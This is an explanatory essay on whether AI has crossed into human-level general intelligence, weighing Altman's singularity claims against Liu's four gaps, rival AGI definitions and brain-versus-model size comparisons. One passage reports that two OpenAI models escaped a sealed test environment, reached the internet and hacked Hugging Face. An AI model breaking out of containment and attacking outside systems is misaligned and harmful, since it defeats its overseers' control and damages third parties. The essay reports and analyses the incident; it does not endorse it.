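# Has AI crossed a threshold toward human-level general intelligence? The claim and the measured gaps

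## Altman's claim and the four gaps held against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. The "singularity" is an older and larger idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at everything, including designing machines, so it would design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, treats that passage as the core of the idea. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), start instead from the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 defined the singularity as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself,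 too fast for people to predict or control.

For decades the singularity was mostly a subject for futurists. Since 2025 the heads of some of the largest AI companies have said that it has begun, or nearly has, and other people who work on AI have answered that today's systems are still far from human intelligence.

### What Altman wrote and said

The best-known claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted on his personal blog in June 2025, opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing, not even light, can escape. Altman uses it to mean a point after which nobody can reverse the course of AI. "Takeoff" is a term AI researchers use, which Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains as the moment when AI begins to improve itself.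 Kahn adds that people argue over fast and slow versions, and takes the word "gentle" as a sign that Altman expects a fairly slow one.

Altman's grounds for saying that takeoff had started were fairly modest. Scientists report that AI makes them two or three times as productive. AI researchers can use the same tools, so today's AI helps to build its successor. If they ever do a decade of research in a year, the pace of progress will be quite different. Altman conceded that the current process falls short of a system rewriting its own code without human involvement, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. He also described an economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and a physical one, in which robots may one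 day build other robots.

In the essay, Altman also predicts that 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights (OpenAI has since claimed progress on several long-standing mathematical problems), and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Reports sometimes omit these hedges. *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, in The Indian Express, changes the second prediction to robots being commonplace by 2027.

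Thirteen months later, Altman went further. On an episode of the podcast "Relentless" released on 25 July 2026, he said that we are "now, like, in the singularity", and that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that a few days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Elon Musk had been making the same argument as Altman since January, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred to say that we are in the "foothills" of the singularity. Declarations of an "AGI era" followed in September.

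### Three assertions in one

In his two statements, Altman claims that models have reached a human level, that progress has changed in kind, and that nobody can undo the change. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

Altman's claims about human-level AI are more careful than his headlines suggest. He wrote that OpenAI and others had built systems "smarter than people in many ways" and that superintelligence was close, which implies it had not yet arrived. He also wrote that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but his evidence is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which shows its reach rather than its ability. To test whether models match people, researchers need to define the human level and then have people and models do the same tasks under comparable conditions.

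A change in kind would mean that AI now contributes enough to AI research for progress to become self-reinforcing. A high test score cannot establish this. A series of measurements over time could, if it showed a visible break in the trend and there was some reason to think that AI's own work caused the break. Models' overall ability does not settle the question either. A model that was superb at programming and poor at nearly everything else might set off a takeoff if programming is what limits AI research. Models could also match people at everything while a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace.

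Test scores and trend lines reveal little about irreversibility, which is a question of control. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues that people can still shut the systems off. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who makes a similar point about the Hugging Face incident. Jackson says the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus adds that greed is the main reason no one shuts the systems off. This weakens his case a little, because if competition reliably stops every company from doing so, AI may be about as hard to reverse as if it couldn't be shut off.

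Altman seems ambivalent about whether the future is fixed. On the same podcast, The Indian Express reports, he called the present one of those "decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another". He was talking about whether AI leads to authoritarianism or to liberty, so perhaps he thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive but the politics around it are still open. That view is coherent but weaker than the black hole metaphor suggests.

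Altman's readers interpret the metaphor differently. Kahn takes the event horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself, which is the claim about a change in kind. Lewis Liu, whose reply comes below, takes it to be the point where AI becomes part of every part of our lives. That could happen without a takeoff, as it did with electricity.

### An event horizon on a smooth curve

Near the end of the essay, Altman writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". This is hard to reconcile mathematically with an event horizon.

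Let $x$ stand for the capability of AI, supposing that a single number could measure it. Exponential growth means

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{kt}$$

so $x$ always takes the same time to double. Every stretch of such a curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch. The future looks steep and the past looks flat from wherever one happens to stand, and this would have been just as true in 1990. Nothing on the curve marks the spot where a takeoff starts.

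A singularity in the mathematician's sense needs growth that speeds up even in percentage terms, for instance

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - kx_0 t}$$

which runs off to infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(kx_0)$. Nobody expects literal infinity, since chips and electricity would run short first. But recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect something of this shape for a while, because the better the AI gets, the more it adds to the rate of its own improvement. So the two halves of Altman's picture predict different data. On one smooth exponential, doubling times stay constant. A takeoff that began at some particular date ought to show up as doubling times that get shorter from about then.

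The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered a way to reconcile a smooth transition with a point of no return. In a remark to Business Insider that appears in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he points out that a person who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon while everything still seems the same as before. But if nothing looks different at the crossing, Altman cannot have seen it either, and the fact that life in 2025 felt normal counts neither for nor against his claim. He would need some other evidence that the point of no return has passed, and his essay gives none.

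Quiroz-Gutierrez notes a related difficulty. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the singularity in a 2005 book, meant an unmistakable break, so people could tell if it had not happened. Altman describes a gradual change, which means each new AI capability can be taken as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Marcus is blunter, calling the essay self-contradictory and saying it doesn't define its main term.

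### How a language model works

The replies to Altman depend on how ChatGPT and its rivals learn. These systems run on large language models, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The models process and generate text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word on average. A model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

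Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

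Then the developers normally freeze the weights and release the model. Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney emphasize this step. They write that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical before and after the break-in.

The text in front of the model does change during use. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Models can learn from this text, which researchers call in-context learning. Given the rules of a card game invented this morning and a few sample hands, a good model may well play it passably. This doesn't change the model's weights, so once the text is gone, the model retains nothing of the game.

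A harness is the software around a model that controls what goes into the context window, which notes the system keeps and which tools it can use. An "agent" is a model that a harness runs in a loop until a task is finished. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a test score always reflects both the model and the harness.

### Liu's reply

On 26 June 2025, about two weeks after Altman's essay, the London business newspaper City A.M. published Liu's case against it, *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?* Liu places himself between the people who think AGI is here or very near and those who think language models are parrots with some useful applications. He argues that models trail the human brain in four ways.

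- Scale: the adult brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), against about 1.8 trillion parameters in GPT-4, which Liu took to be the largest model of the day.
- Flexibility: synapses strengthen, weaken and form anew with experience, while a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.
- Efficiency: the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and by Liu's estimate GPT-4 needs 100 to 1,000 times as much power to produce a fraction of the brain's output.
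- Learning: a person absorbs a friend's new phone number without losing anything already known, whereas a model, on Liu's account, has to go through training again to take in new information.

Liu grants that models might catch up in size within a few years. He doubts this would be enough, because he sees performance levelling off as developers add parameters and data, and because the supply of good text is finite and AI-generated text is spoiling it. He still expects major breakthroughs, but not soon enough to justify Altman's language.

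Liu defines AGI as AI "genuinely smarter than humans", and at one point as "true, genuine conscious AGI". Both are higher bars than matching people at cognitive tasks, and Altman makes no claim about consciousness in his essay. Two of the gaps, scale and efficiency, describe the machine rather than its abilities. A system might be much smaller than a brain and waste a lot of electricity, yet still draft a contract as well as a lawyer. None of the four gaps measures how fast AI is improving or whether anyone could stop it. So although Liu's title refers to the event horizon, his argument is almost entirely about whether AI has reached the human level.

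The exception is the learning gap, which also bears on self-improvement. If a model keeps nothing from its own work, it can improve only through another training run or changes to the software around it. Riemer and Peter build much of their case on this. They accept that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for their own harnesses, but say a person starts each of these loops. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Altman had conceded most of this with the word "larval". The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether a loop that involves people should count as the start of a takeoff.

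Both men have a commercial interest in how AI is judged. Altman sells AI, and OpenAI has been preparing to list on the stock market, which gives him a reason to describe its products as a turning point in history. Liu makes this point himself, and says such talk is also useful for influencing public policy and headlines. But Liu writes as an "AI founder, scientist, and investor". The column names him as co-founder and chief executive of Eigen Technologies, and the newspaper's author page lists him in the same roles at another firm, Twin-1 AI. His advice to judge AI by its practical uses suits someone who sells them. These interests are a good reason to check both men's figures, but not to assume that either man is wrong.

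### Two meanings of flexibility

Flexibility, one of Liu's four words, has two meanings that need to be separated before anyone can test for it. Liu means that the brain physically changes its own connections, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In everyday use, flexibility means coping with unfamiliar tasks, which is closer to what Riemer and Peter have in mind when they call AI hopeless at some things any child can do.

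A model can handle something new while its weights stay frozen, as it does when it plays a card game invented this morning. A highly plastic network, whose weights change after each example, may still be useless at any task unlike the ones it practised. So the fact that a model's parameters are fixed, which nobody in this debate disputes, does not show that it will fail at unfamiliar problems; that can only be shown by testing it on them.

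But success at them would not answer Liu's complaint. Bostrom, again in The Week, compares using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Such a recruit may solve an unfamiliar problem on Monday and, unless someone has left a note, have to solve it from scratch on Tuesday.

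## Definitions of human-level intelligence and the answers they give

Two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has human-level intelligence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the common claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only where the definition was based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require reaching a set level on a graded scale, having a human-like profile on ability tests, or learning efficiently. It could not be judged under an economic definition, because there was too little evidence of AI replacing workers. The individual verdicts are uncertain, since Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and better models have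 appeared since. But the verdicts differ because the definitions do, and they will keep differing until a model meets every definition.

### Gubrud and the OpenAI Charter

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in 1997. His definition, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. He suggested it for a book, where it meant systems with some self-understanding that could learn to solve unfamiliar problems.

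Gubrud's definition covers both the machine itself and its usefulness. Liu's comparison of synapses and parameters is relevant to the machine's complexity, but would be irrelevant under most later definitions. The human in Gubrud's comparison is whoever would otherwise do the job. "Essentially any phase" is a demanding standard, because a system would fail it by being useless in a single large class of operations.

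OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth, meaning many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that nobody has to direct each step. The comparison is presumably with people who do the work for a living, so the bar is closer to a professional than to an average adult. How the system learned the work makes no difference, so it could qualify even if it had read more text than a thousand people could in their lifetimes. It could also qualify if it forgot every conversation.

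The Charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or how to treat physical work, which is also economically valuable. To meet the definition, a model would have to outperform paid workers on a representative sample of their work, with little supervision. Benchmarks of office work are a step towards testing this. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. But the 59.3% score doesn't mean that Astra can do 59.3% of office work, or do it better than office staff.

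For several years a lot of money depended on this vague sentence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement that gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, a declaration that a panel of independent experts would have to verify. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on GPT-6, in April 2026 the two companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition wrong. The expert panel partly addressed that problem by having outsiders check OpenAI's verdict, but its members would still have had to decide what "most" meant.

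### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale that grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The "Emerging" level is below all of these. To count as general, a system has to reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On this scale, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso system, and the language models of 2024 were general systems at the Emerging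 level.

A Competent AGI would perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults or better across most tasks, a breadth no person has ever had. A median accountant meets that standard in accounting but is probably very bad at translating Polish or reading X-rays. Someone who says models have not reached even the Competent level may therefore be holding them to a standard that every human fails.

DeepMind's newer framework, proposed by Burnell and colleagues, uses an easier comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could easily beat the median member of this group at tax law but lose to the median tax accountant, so the same model can pass or fail depending on the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues also find that existing tests leave large gaps in areas such as learning and social understanding, and that many of the good tests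 are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. These problems make it hard to place a current model on either scale with much confidence.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scale because it treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees instead. This would help classify current models, which do many things well but fail at others, and so don't fit comfortably in either category.

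### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet thinks these definitions measure the wrong thing. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills.

His reason is that developers can give a program skill without making it intelligent, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of the public getting access, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also imagines a simple table that stores past situations with the right move for each, and copies the move from the closest match. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but no one would call it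 intelligent.

In simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are what the learner already knows about the task at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the test differs from the practice, and Chollet defines it as

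$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol}, \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and $\text{IS}_0$ is the learner before it starts practicing. Sol is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and TrainSol is the shortest one that is perfect on the practice examples. The fraction is the share of the solution that neither the practice nor the learner's starting knowledge supplies. If the solution that worked on the practice examples also works on the test, the fraction is zero, and the system gets no credit for intelligence however high its score.

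Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players reach the same skill at a new game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and that both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, while the slow one needs 2.3 because it has to see the same facts repeatedly. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 for the quick learner and 0.5/(0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2 for the slow one. The quick learner therefore counts as five times as intelligent at this game, even though the two play it equally well.

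In Chollet's comparison, the range of tasks should be what a typical person can learn, and the level to reach on each task is a human expert's. People and machines should also start with similar basic knowledge, such as that objects don't vanish and that small numbers can be added. No program can compute $H$ in general, so actual tests can only approximate the measure by giving people and machines unfamiliar problems and counting how much they need to solve them.

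It isn't obvious how to apply Chollet's definition to a language model. In his scheme, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the frozen network it produces merely has some skill. But a frozen network that picks up a new card game from a few sample hands is itself acting as a learner, and its pretraining then counts as priors. Chollet counts only knowledge relevant to the task against a system, so irrelevant training text has almost no effect on its score. The score therefore depends on how closely the new game resembles something in the training data, which outsiders usually can't check.

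Business Standard reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in Chollet's line, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves and 62.7% with the standard one. Whether even a perfect score would amount to intelligence is a separate question. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

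### The argument that human-level AI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the best models of the time were already AGI despite their flaws, because a system can be general long before it performs well. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was primitive by later standards.

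In February 2026, *Nature* published a more detailed case in a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science. Erika Johnson summarised it for the University of California San Diego, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes parts of it, followed by a long argument among philosophers.

Chen and his co-authors begin with a common informal definition, by which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They assume that people have general intelligence. We recognise it in others from what they say and do, without examining their brains, and Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines the same way. In their view, a machine doesn't have to be perfect, be good at everything, or think as people do to qualify.

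They sort the evidence into tiers and conclude that the best models have cleared all but the top one, and that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models. The lowest tier is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Above it are expert feats such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the top are revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

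No single person passes every test, so a definition of human-level intelligence can't require mastery of everything. An accountant who can't read X-rays could have learned to, so her failure reflects her training rather than her capacity. This premise is less useful for assessing the failures that critics care about, which involve abilities nearly everyone has, such as remembering on Tuesday what they worked out on Monday. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one basic faculty, such as memory or learning, will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

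David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, answers this well by comparing the weaknesses of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, in which patients cannot form lasting memories. He says such patients may still be generally intelligent. He seems right about the patients, but the comparison lowers the claim from matching a typical person to matching a person with a severe disability, who would struggle to hold most jobs.

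Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale with humans at one point on it. They expect AI to be far above people in some areas and below them in others, in unfamiliar patterns. If they are right, an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a teenager, because in people that ability comes with many others. For the same reason, one silly mistake is weaker evidence that a model lacks general ability.

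The premise about mechanisms is more controversial. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an old objection. In principle, an immense look-up table could contain a sensible reply to every possible message and pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent. So behaviour can't define intelligence, and how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe but says this doesn't affect the conceptual point.

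Maudlin is right that mechanism matters, but his example doesn't show that the mechanism has to resemble a human one. The table's flaw is that it does no work on a new problem, and Chollet's table of game moves has the same flaw. Researchers can give a language model problems it has not seen to investigate whether it does such work.

Chen and his co-authors also seem to change their definition. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they start from the tasks humans can do, but then dismiss requiring physical skills as a bias in favour of humans. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. They also write that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. This may be a sensible view of intelligence, but OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous"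 systems, so its definition could remain unmet even if they are completely right.

### The reply in Nature

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in Nature. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that the comment confuses good test results with general intelligence and weakens a term that used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They are right that learning new things was part of the early meaning, as it is in the book Legg named. Their claim that the meaning then stayed broadly stable for many years is doubtful. Gubrud's definition was largely about usefulness, and Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

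Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often gave the same final ratings. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while models tended to give confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors take this to show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. But misplaced confidence is also behaviour, and the researchers found it by looking at more than the final ratings. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that models match people, but only weak evidence against judging intelligence by behaviour.

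The reply also cites small effects on productivity and the small number of firms with clear returns, which is odd because it criticises other people for redefining AGI in economic terms. Weak economic results count against the Charter definition, but they are weaker evidence against a claim about cognition, since firms may take years to reorganise around a capable tool.

### Broad ability or broad training data

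The most serious objection to the "already here" argument is that a model can be good at many things just because its training data covered them. In people, breadth is evidence of an ability to learn, because nobody has time to practise everything. A model trained on much of what people have written may have practised nearly everything already. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk grants that large models are superb at covering many tasks but says they have made much less progress in adapting without human help.

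Chen and his co-authors respond to a version of this objection, which is that children learn concepts from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but general intelligence is also supposed to cover unfamiliar games, and in a game that neither master has seen before, the one who learns faster will probably be far ahead for a long time.

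If the objection is right and breadth comes only from the coverage of the training data, performance should fall sharply on tasks unlike anything in that data. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the time behaved this way, but left open whether later methods would generalise better. If a model learned unfamiliar games about as quickly as people do, that would be strong evidence that breadth doesn't come only from coverage.

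How much this matters depends on the definition. An employer who wants invoices processed has no reason to care whether the model has seen a million similar invoices. Chollet accepts that adding data is a fair strategy for someone who only wants skill at a known task. So under the Charter's definition, broad data could be enough if it covers most paid work and that work doesn't change too quickly.

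### Moving goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American attributes one version of this complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine has it, to keep humans special. Chess lost its status as a sign of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2025, researchers in San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and the result received little news coverage.

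Sceptics answer that the old tests turned out to be bad proxies. Chollet's example is chess. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, several kinds of learning and complex perception, so a program that mastered it should have had to master those as well. Humans do use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it was no use outside similar board games. Chess lost its value as a test because Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it without planning or learning, not because anyone later decided that those abilities were unimportant.

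One can make a similar argument about the Turing test. A perfect imitation of a person should do about as well as real people. Johnson reports that GPT-4.5 did much better than the humans, which suggests that the judges were relying on poor cues. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors write that a much weaker program, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed years earlier by exploiting gullible judges.

This defence works only for critics who can explain what the old test failed to measure and who name the next test before seeing its results. Chollet did both. A critic who denies after each success that it showed real intelligence, but never says what would, deserves Hofstadter's complaint. People can also move the goalposts the other way, by making the definition easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors make this charge against people who replace flexibility with a list of test scores, and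 a company that would gain from declaring AGI has a motive to choose an easy definition.

Some researchers would rather drop the question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking specific dangerous capabilities, such as advanced cyberattacks, because abilities arrive unevenly and there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI. A system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. This is good advice for governments, but it doesn't help assess a claim like Altman's, which compares models with people in general.

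The table sets the definitions side by side. "Disputed" marks answers on which informed people disagree even when they accept the same test results.

| Definition | Human comparison | Evidence needed | Answer on the current record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Usable in almost any operation that needs human intelligence, with complexity and speed like the brain's | No, since people still set the goals and check the results in much of the work |
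| OpenAI Charter (2018) | People who do the work for pay | Better results than workers in most of the economy, with little supervision | Not shown; no agreed meaning of "most" |
| Levels of AGI (2023), "Competent" | The median skilled adult at each task | That level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | "Emerging" in 2024; unclear for newer models, because the tests have gaps |
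| Chollet (2019) | A typical person's range, an expert's skill | Expert skill at unfamiliar tasks from as little prior knowledge and experience as people need | Disputed: results vary with the harness, and nobody agrees how to count pretraining |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) | An individual person | Good conversation and expert results in several fields | Disputed: yes for its authors, no for Quattrociocchi and colleagues |

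## Brains and models compared in size, computation and energy

Liu's simplest argument is about size. He estimates that an adult brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses and uses a reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which makes the model 0.4 to 1.8 per cent as large as the brain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, confirms in its profile *GPT-4* that OpenAI has never disclosed the number of parameters. Models have also grown since GPT-4. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, or 1 to 5 per cent of Liu's synapse count.

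### What it means to count a synapse as a parameter

Synapses and parameters do similar jobs. A parameter typically multiplies a signal passing between units of an artificial network, and a synapse strengthens or weakens a signal passing between neurons. But the ratio of their numbers is a fair measure of relative size only if a synapse and a parameter hold about the same amount of information and do about the same amount of work.

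Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information a synapse can store. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue about six thousandths of a millimetre across from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, the outgoing fibre of one neuron made two synapses onto the same branch of another. Two such synapses have the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. Their sizes typically varied by only about 8%, while the largest synapses in the sample were about 60 times the size of the smallest. Since size closely tracks strength, they calculated that synapses could have at least 26 distinguishable strengths within this range, or $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits per synapse. The estimate depends on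 fewer than two dozen pairs, all from one region of the rat brain.

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. At that size, GPT-4 would take up 3.6 terabytes, compared with 59 to 290 terabytes for the synapses, which raises the ratio to between 1 and 6 per cent. This estimate is still crude, because not all of the 16 bits carry useful information.

It is also unclear how much of its synaptic storage a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* supports a higher total, since a brain can store information in where synapses form as well as in how strong they are. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* suggests a lower one, because in its model of a small network, the number of strengths a synapse can take barely affects how much information it stores. *Artificial Stupidity* repeats Alan Turing's limits for the brain's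 storage, $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits. GPT-4's parameters, at 16 bits each, would total about 3 per cent of the upper limit and almost 3,000 times the lower one.

The amount of computation is even harder to compare. While at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much it would take to match a brain. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he mentions a model by Beniaguev and colleagues that uses a deep neural network to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. Scaled up to a whole brain, it could imply $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations a second, or $10^{10}$ for each of the brain's roughly $10^{11}$ neurons. The simpler models that Carlsmith considers reasonable need between 100 and a million operations a second per neuron.

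If the model that requires more computation is right, a single neuron is more like a small network than a simple switch, and Liu's ratio is far too favorable to GPT-4. But imitating a system can take much more computation than the system itself performs. For example, a neural network that learned to imitate a pocket calculator would do far more arithmetic than the calculator. Carlsmith similarly notes that this way of counting can overestimate the capacity of ordinary computers.

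Liu himself says that GPT-4 has about as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. Even if he is right about the bee, the two have very different abilities, which is a good reason to distrust the ratio. GPT-4 can draft a contract and a bee can land on a swaying flower, but neither can do the other's task.

### The argument from Broca's area

Liu also derives a one per cent figure from brain volume. Broca's area, which he says handles "LLM-type language functions", takes up less than one per cent of the brain's volume. He suggests that the best models may have reached parity with that one per cent.

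The arithmetic is consistent, because if GPT-4 matched one hundredth of a brain with 1.8 trillion parameters, the whole brain would need 180 trillion, which is within Liu's range for synapses. But the comparison assumes that GPT-4 does what Broca's area does and nothing else. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-4's scores in its profile *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* as 92% on a set of school mathematics problems and 86% on a broad test of academic knowledge. A person needs much more than Broca's area to answer such questions. Broca's area may well also do things that GPT-4 can't. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists have moved away from the idea that each region of the cortex is highly specialised, and that even the visual cortex takes part in movement and learning.

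Carlsmith tried the same kind of step with vision, and his answer depended heavily on guesses. A small image classifier needs about $10^{10}$ operations a second to match the roughly ten images a second that people can recognise. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does this sort of classification, and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. He calls his guesses "very made-up". Depending on which he used, his estimates for the whole brain ranged from $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, a factor of 30,000. Liu's argument has the same two unknowns, and he doesn't estimate either.

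### Parameter counts and test scores

Size alone does not seem to determine a model's ability. GPT-4 scores 122 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, gets the same score with one twenty-fifth of GPT-4's parameters, if the report about GPT-4's size is correct. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* gives a French model released 16 months after GPT-4 a score of 126, and Artificial Analysis lists 123 billion parameters for a later version of that model. The best model on the index now scores 173.

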